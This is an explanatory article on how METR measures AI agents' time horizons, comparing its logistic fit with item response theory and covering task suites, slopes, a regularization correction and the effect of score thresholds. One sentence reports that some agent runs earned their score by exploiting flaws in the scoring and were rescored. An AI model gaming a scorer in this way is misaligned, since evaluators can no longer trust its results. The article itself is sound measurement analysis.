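# The AI time horizon fit as an item response model with human completion time as difficulty

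## How agents' time horizons are measured, and what item response theory is

An AI agent is an AI system together with the software that lets it act, for instance by running commands on a computer. Its time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), published in March 2025 by the research non-profit METR, introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the leading agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

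METR's plot of time horizons against release dates became standard evidence in arguments about the speed of AI progress, and newspapers compared it to Moore's law. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each point on the plot is a statistical estimate. A different statistical model can give a different estimate from the same data. The model behind the plot is related to item response theory, a family of models that examiners use to score tests.

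The hours in a time horizon are the time people need for a task, used as a measure of its difficulty, and not the time an agent can work on its own. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new estimates, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and they refer to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which make up most of the tasks.

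### The tasks

METR's first public data release, TH1.0, has 170 tasks from three suites. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 of them, which take people one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench adds seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, such as writing a fast program for a graphics processor, and METR rates each at eight hours. The other 66 belong to SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), a set of single-step questions that take people one to 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote SWAA because systems as weak as GPT-2, from 2019, fail all the longer tasks. A program scores every task. Many tasks are close variants of one another, such as crosswords of several sizes, and METR groups these into task families.

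Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30, with custom graphics-processor code |

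Few tasks take people between 15 seconds and four minutes, because most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. If an agent's horizon falls in this gap, the estimate therefore depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. Success rates also jump at the border between the two suites.

### Human times, runs and the curve

METR measured how long the tasks take by timing people as they attempted them. These timed attempts are called baselines, and the people who make them are called baseliners. For HCAST, METR hired professionals in the relevant fields, gave them the same environment as the agents, and paid bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff timed the SWAA questions on a custom web page, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, too much for a question that takes two seconds. The 2025 paper draws on more than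 800 baselines and 2,529 hours of work.

For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful baselines. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no usable baselines, it uses an expert's estimate, as it does for 29% of the tasks in the current release. Both kinds of number can be quite inaccurate, and the errors carry through to the horizons.

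The agents then attempt the tasks. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and it counts as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs of each agent on each task, and METR now makes six. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent got its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and METR rescores these where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to each agent's successes and failures, using the logarithm of human completion time as the horizontal axis. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted success rate is 50%. In the 2025 data, this is two seconds for GPT-2, about 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and about 110 minutes for its successor o3. The 80% horizons, taken from the same curves, were four to six times shorter.

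The 50% is an average over tasks, and an agent's success rate can vary widely from task to task. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeds at around a third, always fails at around a third, and succeeds on some attempts but not others at the rest.

### The second release and the latest estimates

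In January 2026 METR replaced its task set in a release known as TH1.1. The announcement, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), lists 73 tasks added, 15 removed and 53 revised, for a total of 228. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 task families among them. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those. METR also moved its runs to new evaluation software, which explains a small part of the change in the results. Most of the change came from the tasks and from chance variation in the runs.

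Some horizons changed a lot between the two releases. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old confidence interval, though neither system had changed. A horizon therefore depends on both the agent and the task set, so it isn't safe to mix horizons from the two releases.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, which is a penalty on extreme values of the fitted parameters. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The January figures above predate the correction.

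By then the suite had few tasks left that were hard enough for the newest agents. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are "unreliable" with the current tasks. Mythos Preview was still the latest addition at the start of September. In June METR (2026) tested the next system, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the results set no upper bound on what the system could do.

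The most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents METR's evaluations of public systems on abilities relevant to AI research. It extends the horizon plot with more open-ended tasks and with tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis came out a month earlier and uses the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 AI systems. Its last data point is the one from May.

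### Odds, log-odds and the logistic function

A probability is awkward to describe with a straight line because it cannot go below 0 or above 1. Statisticians therefore convert it to log-odds, which can take any value. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.39. They are 0 when success and failure are equally likely, and about −1.39 when the probability of success is 0.2.

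The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function converts log-odds of 1.39 back to a probability of 80%. Equal steps in log-odds make unequal steps in probability. Adding 1.39 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by four, which raises a probability of 50% to 80%, but adding another 1.39 raises it only to about 94%. This flattening at both ends gives the curve its S shape.

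### What an exam score leaves out

Suppose one pupil gets 80% on an easy exam and another gets 60% on a hard one. Nobody can tell from these scores which pupil is better, because a percentage depends on the questions as much as on the pupil. An agent's score on a task suite has the same problem. In TH1.0, 66 of the 170 tasks take a person half a minute or less, and all 66 come from SWAA. An agent that passed only those 66 would score 39% on the full suite, but zero if METR dropped SWAA.

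Item response theory deals with this by giving each pupil and each question a number of its own. The pupil's number is the ability and the question's is the difficulty, and both lie on one scale, so that it makes sense to subtract one from the other. In the simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the probability that pupil $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i)$$

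where $\theta_j$ is the pupil's ability and $b_i$ the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is $\sigma(0)$, or 50%. A pupil of ability 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1 and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 1. A pupil of ability 0 has 73% and 27% on the same two questions. The gaps in percentage points differ, but in log-odds the first pupil is ahead by exactly 1 on both questions, and would be ahead by 1 on any other. That is what frees the comparison from the choice of exam, provided that the model is right.

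An examiner can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they estimate them by finding the values that make the pupils' right and wrong answers most probable. The pupils need not all answer the same questions. If two exams share some questions, the examiner can use those questions to score pupils who sat different exams on a common scale.

The Rasch model treats all questions as equally informative, which real questions seldom are. A clear question separates pupils just above its difficulty from those just below it, while a muddled one catches strong and weak pupils almost alike. The two-parameter model adds a slope $a_i$ for each question:

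$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

With a slope of 2, a pupil whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a pupil one unit below it succeeds 12% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. The curves of two questions with different slopes cross, so one question can be harder than the other for weak pupils but easier for strong ones. In the Rasch model, the order of difficulty is the same for every pupil.

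Guessing needs another parameter. On a multiple-choice question with four options, even a pupil who knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, whereas both formulas above let the probability sink to zero. The three-parameter model puts in a floor $c_i$:

$$P_{ij} = c_i + (1 - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

With a floor of 0.25, a pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time. Some SWAA tasks can likewise be guessed correctly 25% of the time, but METR's fit has no floor. Kwa and colleagues report that omitting it affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which makes sense because stronger agents seldom need to guess on a three-second question.

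### A scale without a unit

These formulas depend on ability and difficulty only through the difference between them, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. In the two- and three-parameter models, so does doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes. The zero and unit of the scale therefore can't be estimated from the answers, and the analyst has to fix both by convention, for example by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.3 then means that a pupil is 1.3 standard deviations above the average of the pupils in the fit, but it doesn't show what the pupil can do.

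The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that also rests on item response theory and has no outside anchor. Nguyen and Fithian note that this approach lets Epoch AI merge many benchmarks into one index but makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

The alternative is to tie the scale to something outside the test, which others had done before METR. Nguyen and Fithian point to the Lexile Framework for reading, which the psychometrician Jack Stenner helped to develop. It rates a text's difficulty from features such as sentence length and word frequency, and places readers on the same scale, so a reader's score can be used to find books they can manage. METR ties its scale to human time. A task's difficulty is based on how long it takes humans, and an agent's ability is expressed in minutes or hours.

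## The fit written as an item response model

With human time as the measure of difficulty, METR's model gives agent $j$ this probability of success on task $i$:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(\beta_j(\log h_j - \log t_i)\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the task's human time, which METR fixes before it looks at any agent's results. The agent's 50% time horizon $h_j$ and the slope $\beta_j$ of its success curve come from its runs. If a task's human time equals the horizon, the agent's probability of success is 50% whatever the slope.

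The slope is easier to understand in terms of odds. The same equation, rewritten, is

$$\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \left(\frac{h_j}{t_i}\right)^{\beta_j}$$

With a slope of 1, the odds of success are the horizon divided by the human time. An agent with a one-hour horizon then has odds of 2 on a half-hour task and 1/2 on a two-hour task, which are success rates of 67% and 33%. With a slope of 0.5, the odds are the square roots of those odds, and the success rates are 59% and 41%. If the slope were zero, the success rate would not depend on human time.

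These slopes are for natural logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian use base-2 logarithms, so their slope is the fall in log-odds for each doubling of human time. A slope of 0.86 in natural logarithms is about 0.60 per doubling.

### The likelihood

To estimate $h_j$ and $\beta_j$, METR looks for the values that make the agent's results most probable. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, writes out the function in METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. Up to a constant factor, it is the weighted log-likelihood

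$$\ell_j = \sum_i w_i\Big[S_{ij}\log P_{ij} + (1-S_{ij})\log(1-P_{ij})\Big]$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the share of the agent's runs on task $i$ that succeeded, and $w_i$ is a weight that gives tasks from large families less influence.

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of its eight runs on a task, so $S_{ij}$ is 0.75. If the curve predicts 75%, the expression in square brackets is −0.56, the highest value it can take for this task. A prediction of 50% gives −0.69 and a prediction of 95% gives −0.79. The best possible fit would predict every task's success rate exactly, but a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't match all 228 tasks, so the result is a compromise between them. Because $S_{ij}$ is a rate, a task with eight runs counts no more than one with six.

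Nothing in $\ell_j$ depends on any other agent. METR can therefore fit each agent separately, and it does.

### Term by term against the two-parameter model

Kwa and colleagues compare their equation with the two-parameter model in an appendix. Three things change:

| | Two-parameter model | METR's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of task $i$ | $b_i$, learned from the answers | $\log t_i$, known in advance |
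| Ability of agent $j$ | $\theta_j$, on a scale without a unit | $\log h_j$, with $h_j$ in minutes or hours |
| Slope | $a_i$, one per task | $\beta_j$, one per agent |
| Free parameters for 228 tasks and 26 agents | 480 | 52 |

The 480 free parameters are two per task and one per agent, minus the two that set the zero and unit of the scale. In METR's fit, the human completion times set the zero and unit.

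The change to the slope alters what the model can express. In the two-parameter model, a pupil with more ability has a better chance on every question, but the order of the questions from easy to hard can differ between pupils. In METR's fit, the order of difficulty is the same for every agent, because more human time always means a lower chance of success, but one agent can do better than another on short tasks and worse on long ones. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calls METR's fit "almost" a two-parameter model and counts the slope among its non-standard choices.

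Tasks with the same human time can differ a lot in how hard they are for agents. METR's fit has no term for this residual difficulty, so the variation affects the shape of the fitted curve, as Barry pointed out in reply to Moss. The slope in a standard model would not be affected in this way. A shallow slope in METR's fit can therefore mean that an agent is unreliable, or that human time is a poor guide to which tasks it can do.

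### Is it a one-parameter model?

The names "one-parameter" and "two-parameter" count the free parameters of each question, not those of each pupil. In METR's fit, a task enters the equation only through its difficulty, which the fit doesn't estimate. Tasks therefore have no free parameters, so this isn't a one-parameter model. Each agent has two free parameters.

The fit becomes a Rasch-type model only if all agents share one slope $\beta$. Writing $\theta_j = \beta\log h_j$ and $b_i = \beta\log t_i$ then turns the equation into

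$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i)$$

which is the Rasch model. The gap between two agents in log-odds is now the same on every task, namely $\beta\log(h_1/h_2)$. With separate slopes the gap changes with human time, and the property that makes Rasch scores comparable across exams is lost.

Even the shared-slope version is much more restricted than an ordinary Rasch model, which would estimate a separate difficulty for each of the 228 tasks. Here, the human times and the single number $\beta$ determine all the difficulties.

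Psychometricians call models of this kind explanatory, meaning that they predict abilities or difficulties from known features instead of only estimating them. Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson established the term with their 2004 book *Explanatory Item Response Models*. The classic example is Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model from 1973. Fischer replaced each question's difficulty in the Rasch model with a weighted sum of the question's features, such as the operations that a calculus problem requires. Fitting the model then means estimating a few weights instead of many difficulties.

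Fischer's model is the shared-slope fit when its only feature is the logarithm of human time, and $\beta$ is the weight of that feature. METR's headline fit instead lets the weight vary between agents. Both make the strong assumption that questions with the same features are equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian also call one of their models explanatory, but in it human time and task family predict a task's difficulty without fully determining it, so two one-hour tasks in the same family can still differ in difficulty.

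### What METR gained and gave up

In a standard item response model, the agents' answers determine the difficulties, which in turn affect every agent's score. Adding an agent to the data can therefore change the other agents' ability estimates. Under METR's approach, a new agent does not change the existing horizons, which is convenient because METR extends its plot one point at a time.

Kwa and colleagues name two other benefits. The fit gives a horizon in minutes directly, whereas a standard model gives an ability score that would still need converting. And because there are far fewer agents than tasks, a slope per agent needs far fewer parameters than a slope per task.

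They write that in exchange they gave up the tools item response theory offers for designing tests. The main one is a question's Fisher information, which measures how much it would sharpen the ability estimate of a pupil at a given level. Examiners use it to build short tests from the most informative questions. One could compute something similar from METR's curves, but for any given agent it would depend only on human time, so a well-made one-hour task and a muddled one would look equally informative.

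For the same reason, the fit does not reveal bad tasks. In the two-parameter model, a task that weak agents pass about as often as strong ones gets a slope near zero, and a test designer would look at it again. METR has to find these tasks in other ways, such as reading the transcripts of runs. Moss restores the task slopes and also lets difficulty depart from human time, which requires fitting all tasks and agents together. Barry lists task slopes among the reasonable changes that would have required too much restructuring to try in the March note.

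### Horizons at other success rates

METR's equation gives a horizon for any success rate $p$, not just 50%. Setting the probability to $p$ in the odds form gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Inverting both sides turns the left into $(1-p)/p$, which equals $1/p - 1$, and the right into $(t/h)^\beta$. Solving for $t$ gives the $p$-horizon:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

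For $p = 0.5$, the bracket is 1 and the formula gives $h$, the 50% horizon. For $p = 0.8$, the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is $h$ divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on the slope $\beta$.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, because $4^{1/0.86}$ is about 5. That ratio is typical of the 2025 data, where 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between 1.0 and 0.77. On a task that takes people eight hours, eight times the agent's 50% horizon, its odds of success are $(60/480)^{0.86}$, or about 0.17. It would therefore complete about 14% of such tasks, if the curve is right that far out.

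The formula also gives horizons that nobody could check, such as A's 99% horizon of 17 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A second agent, B, has a 50% horizon of 80 minutes, which is longer than A's, and a slope of 0.5. Because $4^{1/0.5}$ is 16, B's 80% horizon is only 5 minutes, less than half of A's. On eight-hour tasks, B succeeds 29% of the time and A 14%. The two curves cross at a human time of about 40 minutes, where both agents succeed about 59% of the time. A has the longer horizon at every success rate above 59%, and B at every rate below it. When slopes differ between agents, which of two agents has the longer horizon can therefore depend on the choice of $p$.

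Of two agents that METR measured in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longer 50% horizon, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the longer 80% horizon. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025) put that agent's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, and a month later METR put Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post, quotes the fitted slopes as 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.40 for Opus 4.5. These appear to be per doubling, so in natural logarithms they are about 0.84 and 0.58. The formula then gives 80% horizons of about 31 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 26 minutes for Opus 4.5, close to METR's published 32 and 27.

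The reversal doesn't support a strong conclusion. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which includes the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the five-minute difference at 80% is small compared with the width of that interval.

The same post shows how badly behaved a comparison of slopes can be. It proposes a different horizon, the human time at which an agent's fitted curve crosses the curve fitted to METR's human baseliners. The crossing point of any two curves satisfies

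$$\log t = \frac{\beta_1\log h_1 - \beta_2\log h_2}{\beta_1 - \beta_2}$$

and when the slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the crossing point was 440 minutes. For Opus 4.5, whose slope of 0.40 was close to the baseliners' 0.38, it was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The author warns against taking this number literally, since a small error in either slope would change it enormously.

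### The penalty that flattened the curves

Both of those horizons date from before METR's correction of 3 March 2026, and the mistake it corrected was about slopes. Until then, METR's code had not been maximizing the log-likelihood alone. According to Barry, it maximized

$$C\,\ell_j - \beta_j^2 \qquad\text{with } C = 10$$

The second term is the regularization penalty, which grows with the square of the slope. It pulls the slope towards zero, where human time would make no difference to success. There was no good reason to do this, and it made every fitted curve somewhat shallower than the data supported.

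The penalty applies only to the slope, so the fit can still raise or lower the whole curve. It does so until the task-weighted average of the predicted success rates matches the agent's actual average. A penalized curve therefore roughly pivots around a point in the middle of the tasks, and flattening it moves the 50% point away from that pivot. This lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong agent, whose 50% point is to the right of the pivot, among the longer tasks, and shortens that of a weak agent, whose 50% point is to the left.

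For illustration, suppose the pivot is at 30 minutes, and that a strong agent succeeds at 75% of tasks of that length and a weak agent at 25%. Lowering the slope from 0.86 to 0.80 then has these effects:

| | Slope 0.86 | Slope 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, 50% horizon | 108 min | 118 min |
| Strong agent, 80% horizon | 21.5 min | 20.9 min |
| Weak agent, 50% horizon | 8.4 min | 7.6 min |
| Weak agent, 80% horizon | 1.7 min | 1.3 min |

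The numbers are invented, but Barry found the same pattern in the real fits. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong agents and lowered those of weak ones, with little effect on agents in between. It generally lowered 80% horizons, most of all for early agents. METR fixed this by raising $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that the trend over time hardly changed. The horizon of a single strong agent is more sensitive to the penalty. By early 2026, the suite had few tasks long enough to show how quickly the best agents' success rates fall, so their horizons depended more on the assumed shape of the curve, and even a modest penalty could change them.

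### One slope for all agents

Pulling slopes towards their average might make sense even if pulling them towards zero does not, because an agent whose runs give little information about its slope would get a typical one. Barry tried this and found that predictions for tasks outside the fitted data kept improving as the pull got stronger. The strongest possible pull gives every agent the same slope, so Barry included that version in a comparison of about a dozen ways to fit the success curve, some of which were not logistic.

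The comparison used leave-one-family-out validation. For each agent and task family, Barry removed all of the agent's runs on that family, fitted the curve to the remaining data, and compared the predicted success rate on each removed task with the actual result. Leaving out one task at a time would have been too easy a test, because an agent's success on a small crossword is good evidence of how it will do on a slightly larger one.

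Barry measured the errors by the squared difference between the predicted and observed success rates and by the log-likelihood of the held-out results. The shared-slope logistic curve had the smallest error on both measures. Barry concluded that the noise added by estimating a slope for each agent outweighs the benefit.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison in October 2026 with a stricter split. They divided the 79 families into five groups and removed all agents' runs on one group at a time before predicting them. In Barry's test, the other agents' runs on the held-out family stay in the data and can slightly influence the shared slope, which could improve the shared-slope model's predictions but not the separate-slope model's.

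Nguyen and Fithian also scored the predictions in four ways, two of which match Barry's apart from weighting. The other two measure the quality of the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The score for the 50% horizon adds a fixed penalty for each failed run on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and for each successful run on a longer one. The score for the 80% horizon works the same way but penalizes the failures four times as heavily as the successes. To reduce noise, they averaged each of these two scores over nearby success rates. They calculated all four scores under three weightings, which treat tasks equally, treat families equally, or fall in between.

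The shared slope did better on 11 of these 12 scores. The exception was the score for the 50% horizon with all tasks weighted equally. This exception matters somewhat because METR plots the 50% horizon, but the shared slope did better on the same score under the other two weightings.

The scores overlap heavily and all come from the same runs, so eleven out of twelve is less decisive than it sounds. Nguyen and Fithian also don't report how large the differences were. Both tests use METR's task suite, so the second confirms that the result holds with a different split and different scores, but not that it would hold for other tasks.

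A shared slope can predict better even if the agents' true slopes differ. Fitting a separate slope for each agent can capture real differences between agents, but it also fits noise from the particular tasks in the suite. The tests show that, with the current number of tasks, the second effect outweighs the first. A larger suite might reveal differences worth modelling.

With a shared slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons would be the same for every agent. On a log scale, the plot of 80% horizons would be the 50% plot shifted down, and agents A and B could no longer swap places between the two. METR would also lose part of the benefit of fitting agents separately, because each new agent would slightly change the shared slope and therefore every agent's horizon. METR could avoid that by estimating the slope once and then keeping it fixed, much as it fixes the human times.

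Using a shared slope instead of a separate one for each agent makes little difference to the 50% horizon for most agents, but it can make a large difference for the strongest. With its own slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Barry's figures imply that the shared slope, which is steeper, gives about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes. Both 50% estimates lie well within METR's interval for that agent. METR's page of current estimates still describes a separate curve for each agent, while Nguyen and Fithian use the shared slope as the baseline for judging their own models.

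## Turning partial scores into success or failure

METR's fit requires each run to be labeled a success or a failure, but the scoring programs often return a score that isn't clearly either. Kwa and colleagues score every HCAST run from 0 to 1. Many HCAST tasks and all SWAA questions return only 0 or 1, but other HCAST tasks give partial credit. The RE-Bench problems have no natural pass mark. Depending on the problem, the score is the logarithm of a program's running time, a text predictor's error, or the share of 175 programming problems solved.

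METR therefore sets a threshold meant to represent human performance on each of these tasks, and counts a run as a success if its score reaches that threshold. In HCAST, the threshold is the target score that METR gave the baseliners. METR also uses this target to decide which baselines count as successful, so it affects the task's human time.

METR gave the RE-Bench baseliners no target and asked them to get the best score they could in eight hours. Each RE-Bench task has a human time of eight hours, and its threshold is the mean score of the attempts that lasted between seven and nine hours. "Eight hours" therefore means slightly different things in the two suites. In HCAST it is the typical time of the people who reached the target, while in RE-Bench it is the time an average attempt takes to reach the threshold, and perhaps half of the attempts fall short. The RE-Bench baseliners could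 also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and therefore the threshold.

These rules at least tie success to something people did. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) describes a common shortcut used elsewhere, which is to split every score into success or failure at 0.5, regardless of what the score measures.

### How the threshold moves the horizon

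Suppose an agent makes eight runs on an eight-hour task and scores 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. The mean human score is 0.75, so METR's rule gives two successes. Suppose also that this is the only long task in the suite, and that all the others take people 30 minutes and the agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on them. With only two different human times, the fitted curve can match both success rates exactly, and the horizon follows from them:

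| Threshold on the long task | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3 of 8 | 3 h 48 min |
| 0.75 | 2 of 8 | 2 h 21 min |
| 0.90 | 1 of 8 | 1 h 35 min |

The agent's work is the same in every row, yet the horizon more than doubles between the strictest threshold and the most lenient.

The table slightly misrepresents the lenient threshold because it uses a human time of eight hours for every threshold. People would reach a score of 0.65 sooner than 0.90, so a lower threshold should be paired with a shorter human time. Changing one without the other changes what the horizon means.

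Adding more long tasks would reduce the effect. If the suite had nine more eight-hour tasks with yes-or-no scoring, and the agent succeeded in 25% of its runs on them, the horizon would vary only between 2 h 15 min and 2 h 27 min under the same change of threshold. The extra tasks wouldn't reduce the effect if they also had partial scores and their thresholds were all too strict or all too lenient. This is a concern for METR's suite, where the longer tasks are more likely to have partial scores. In TH1.0, RE-Bench supplied half of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

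Only five of the 31 tasks that long in TH1.1 come from RE-Bench, but even five can matter. In METR's March 2026 note, Barry refitted the horizons without the publicly available tasks, which include all of RE-Bench. Most agents' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry attributed almost all of that fall to RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Barry thought the high scores were legitimate. But a jump from 0% to 100% can come from a large improvement or from a small one that crosses the threshold, and both affect the fit in the same way once METR has reduced the scores to successes and failures.

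### Thresholding, averaging and collapsing

To compute success rates, METR first applies the threshold to each run separately, which in the example gives two successes and six failures. It then averages these outcomes to get the rate $S_{ij}$, here 0.25. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) points out that if an agent's runs on a task are independent and equally likely to succeed, the number of successes contains all the information about that probability, so the averaging is harmless.

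Some analyses also collapse an agent's runs on a task into a single outcome. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fits a two-parameter model to METR's data and several other benchmarks to estimate how difficult the tasks are for AI systems. It counts an agent as succeeding on a METR task if at least half of its runs succeed. With eight runs, zero to three successes therefore count as a failure, and four to eight count as a success.

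Collapsing an agent's runs on a task into a single success or failure changes nothing for most of METR's data, because in 83% of cases the runs all succeed or all fail, according to Nguyen and Fithian. In the remaining cases, collapsing can change the estimated horizon. For example, an agent might attempt ten one-hour tasks eight times each, succeeding every time on four tasks and twice on each of the other six. Its average success rate is 55%, which suggests a horizon above one hour. After collapsing, its success rate is only 40%, which suggests a horizon below one hour.

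Collapsing scores into success or failure distorts the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon becomes the human completion time at which an agent passes 80% of tasks at least half the time, which is a much weaker standard than succeeding in 80% of runs.

### METR's check with continuous scores

Kwa and colleagues also fitted the curve directly to the scores, without the threshold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was nearly two hours. METR's original estimate was 59 minutes, according to the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, and its later estimates were 56 minutes on TH1.0 and 60 on TH1.1. Changing the scoring therefore made far more difference for this agent than changing the task set, although part of the gap may be because the check used a slightly different set of baselines and a different filter for successful runs.

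The size of the effect is unsurprising because Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in only 4% of its RE-Bench runs, which means almost all its partial progress on those tasks received no credit. Giving credit for that progress raises the curve for long tasks and so lengthens the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues think the continuous version gets more information out of RE-Bench but overstates the horizons of recent agents. On most tasks, an average score of 0.5 is easier to achieve than matching human performance half the time. The invented agent above, for example, has scores that average exactly 0.5, so the continuous fit would give it a horizon of eight hours, although it matched the human score in only a quarter of its runs.

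They also suspect that continuous scoring exaggerates the growth of horizons over time. As agents get better, more of the tasks at the edge of their ability are long, and long tasks tend to give partial credit. However, o3 was above the long-run trend with either kind of scoring.

An average score can also obscure how often an agent's work was usable. In another experiment, Kwa and colleagues had agents work on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, and the repository's maintainers graded the results. They gave 0 to a change that needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 to one that needed minor fixes before it could be merged, 0.75 to one that could be merged despite small flaws, and 1 to one that could be merged as it stood. On one issue, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.45 over five runs. That average is possible with either two or three usable results (scores of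 0.75 or 1), so the agent's success rate could have been 40% or 60%, which are on opposite sides of 50%.

Averages also depend on the scale of the score. If one run produces a program that takes 1 second and another produces one that takes 100 seconds, their mean running time is 50.5 seconds, but averaging the logarithms gives 10 seconds. A fixed threshold, such as 20 seconds, avoids this problem because the first program passes and the second fails on either scale.

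### Fractional logit

Fitting a logistic curve directly to scores between 0 and 1 is an established method, known as fractional logit. Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, developed it to study what share of a firm's employees join its pension plan. If $y_{ij}$ is agent $j$'s mean score on task $i$, the method assumes that

$$E[y_{ij}] = \sigma\big(\beta_j(\log h_j - \log t_i)\big)$$

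and chooses $h_j$ and $\beta_j$ to maximize METR's log-likelihood $\ell_j$, with the mean score $y_{ij}$ in place of the success rate $S_{ij}$. Because a success rate is itself a fraction, METR's usual fit is already a fractional logit.

If the equation for the mean is right, the method's estimates approach the true values as the data grow, whatever the distribution of the scores. The method can also handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, which a linear regression on the log-odds cannot, because their log-odds are infinite. In Papke and Wooldridge's data, about 40% of the participation rates were exactly 1. However, the standard errors need a different formula, since partial scores usually vary less than successes and failures with the same mean.

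The parameter $h_j$ then becomes the human time at which the agent's expected score is 0.5, so "50% horizon" would be a misleading name for it.

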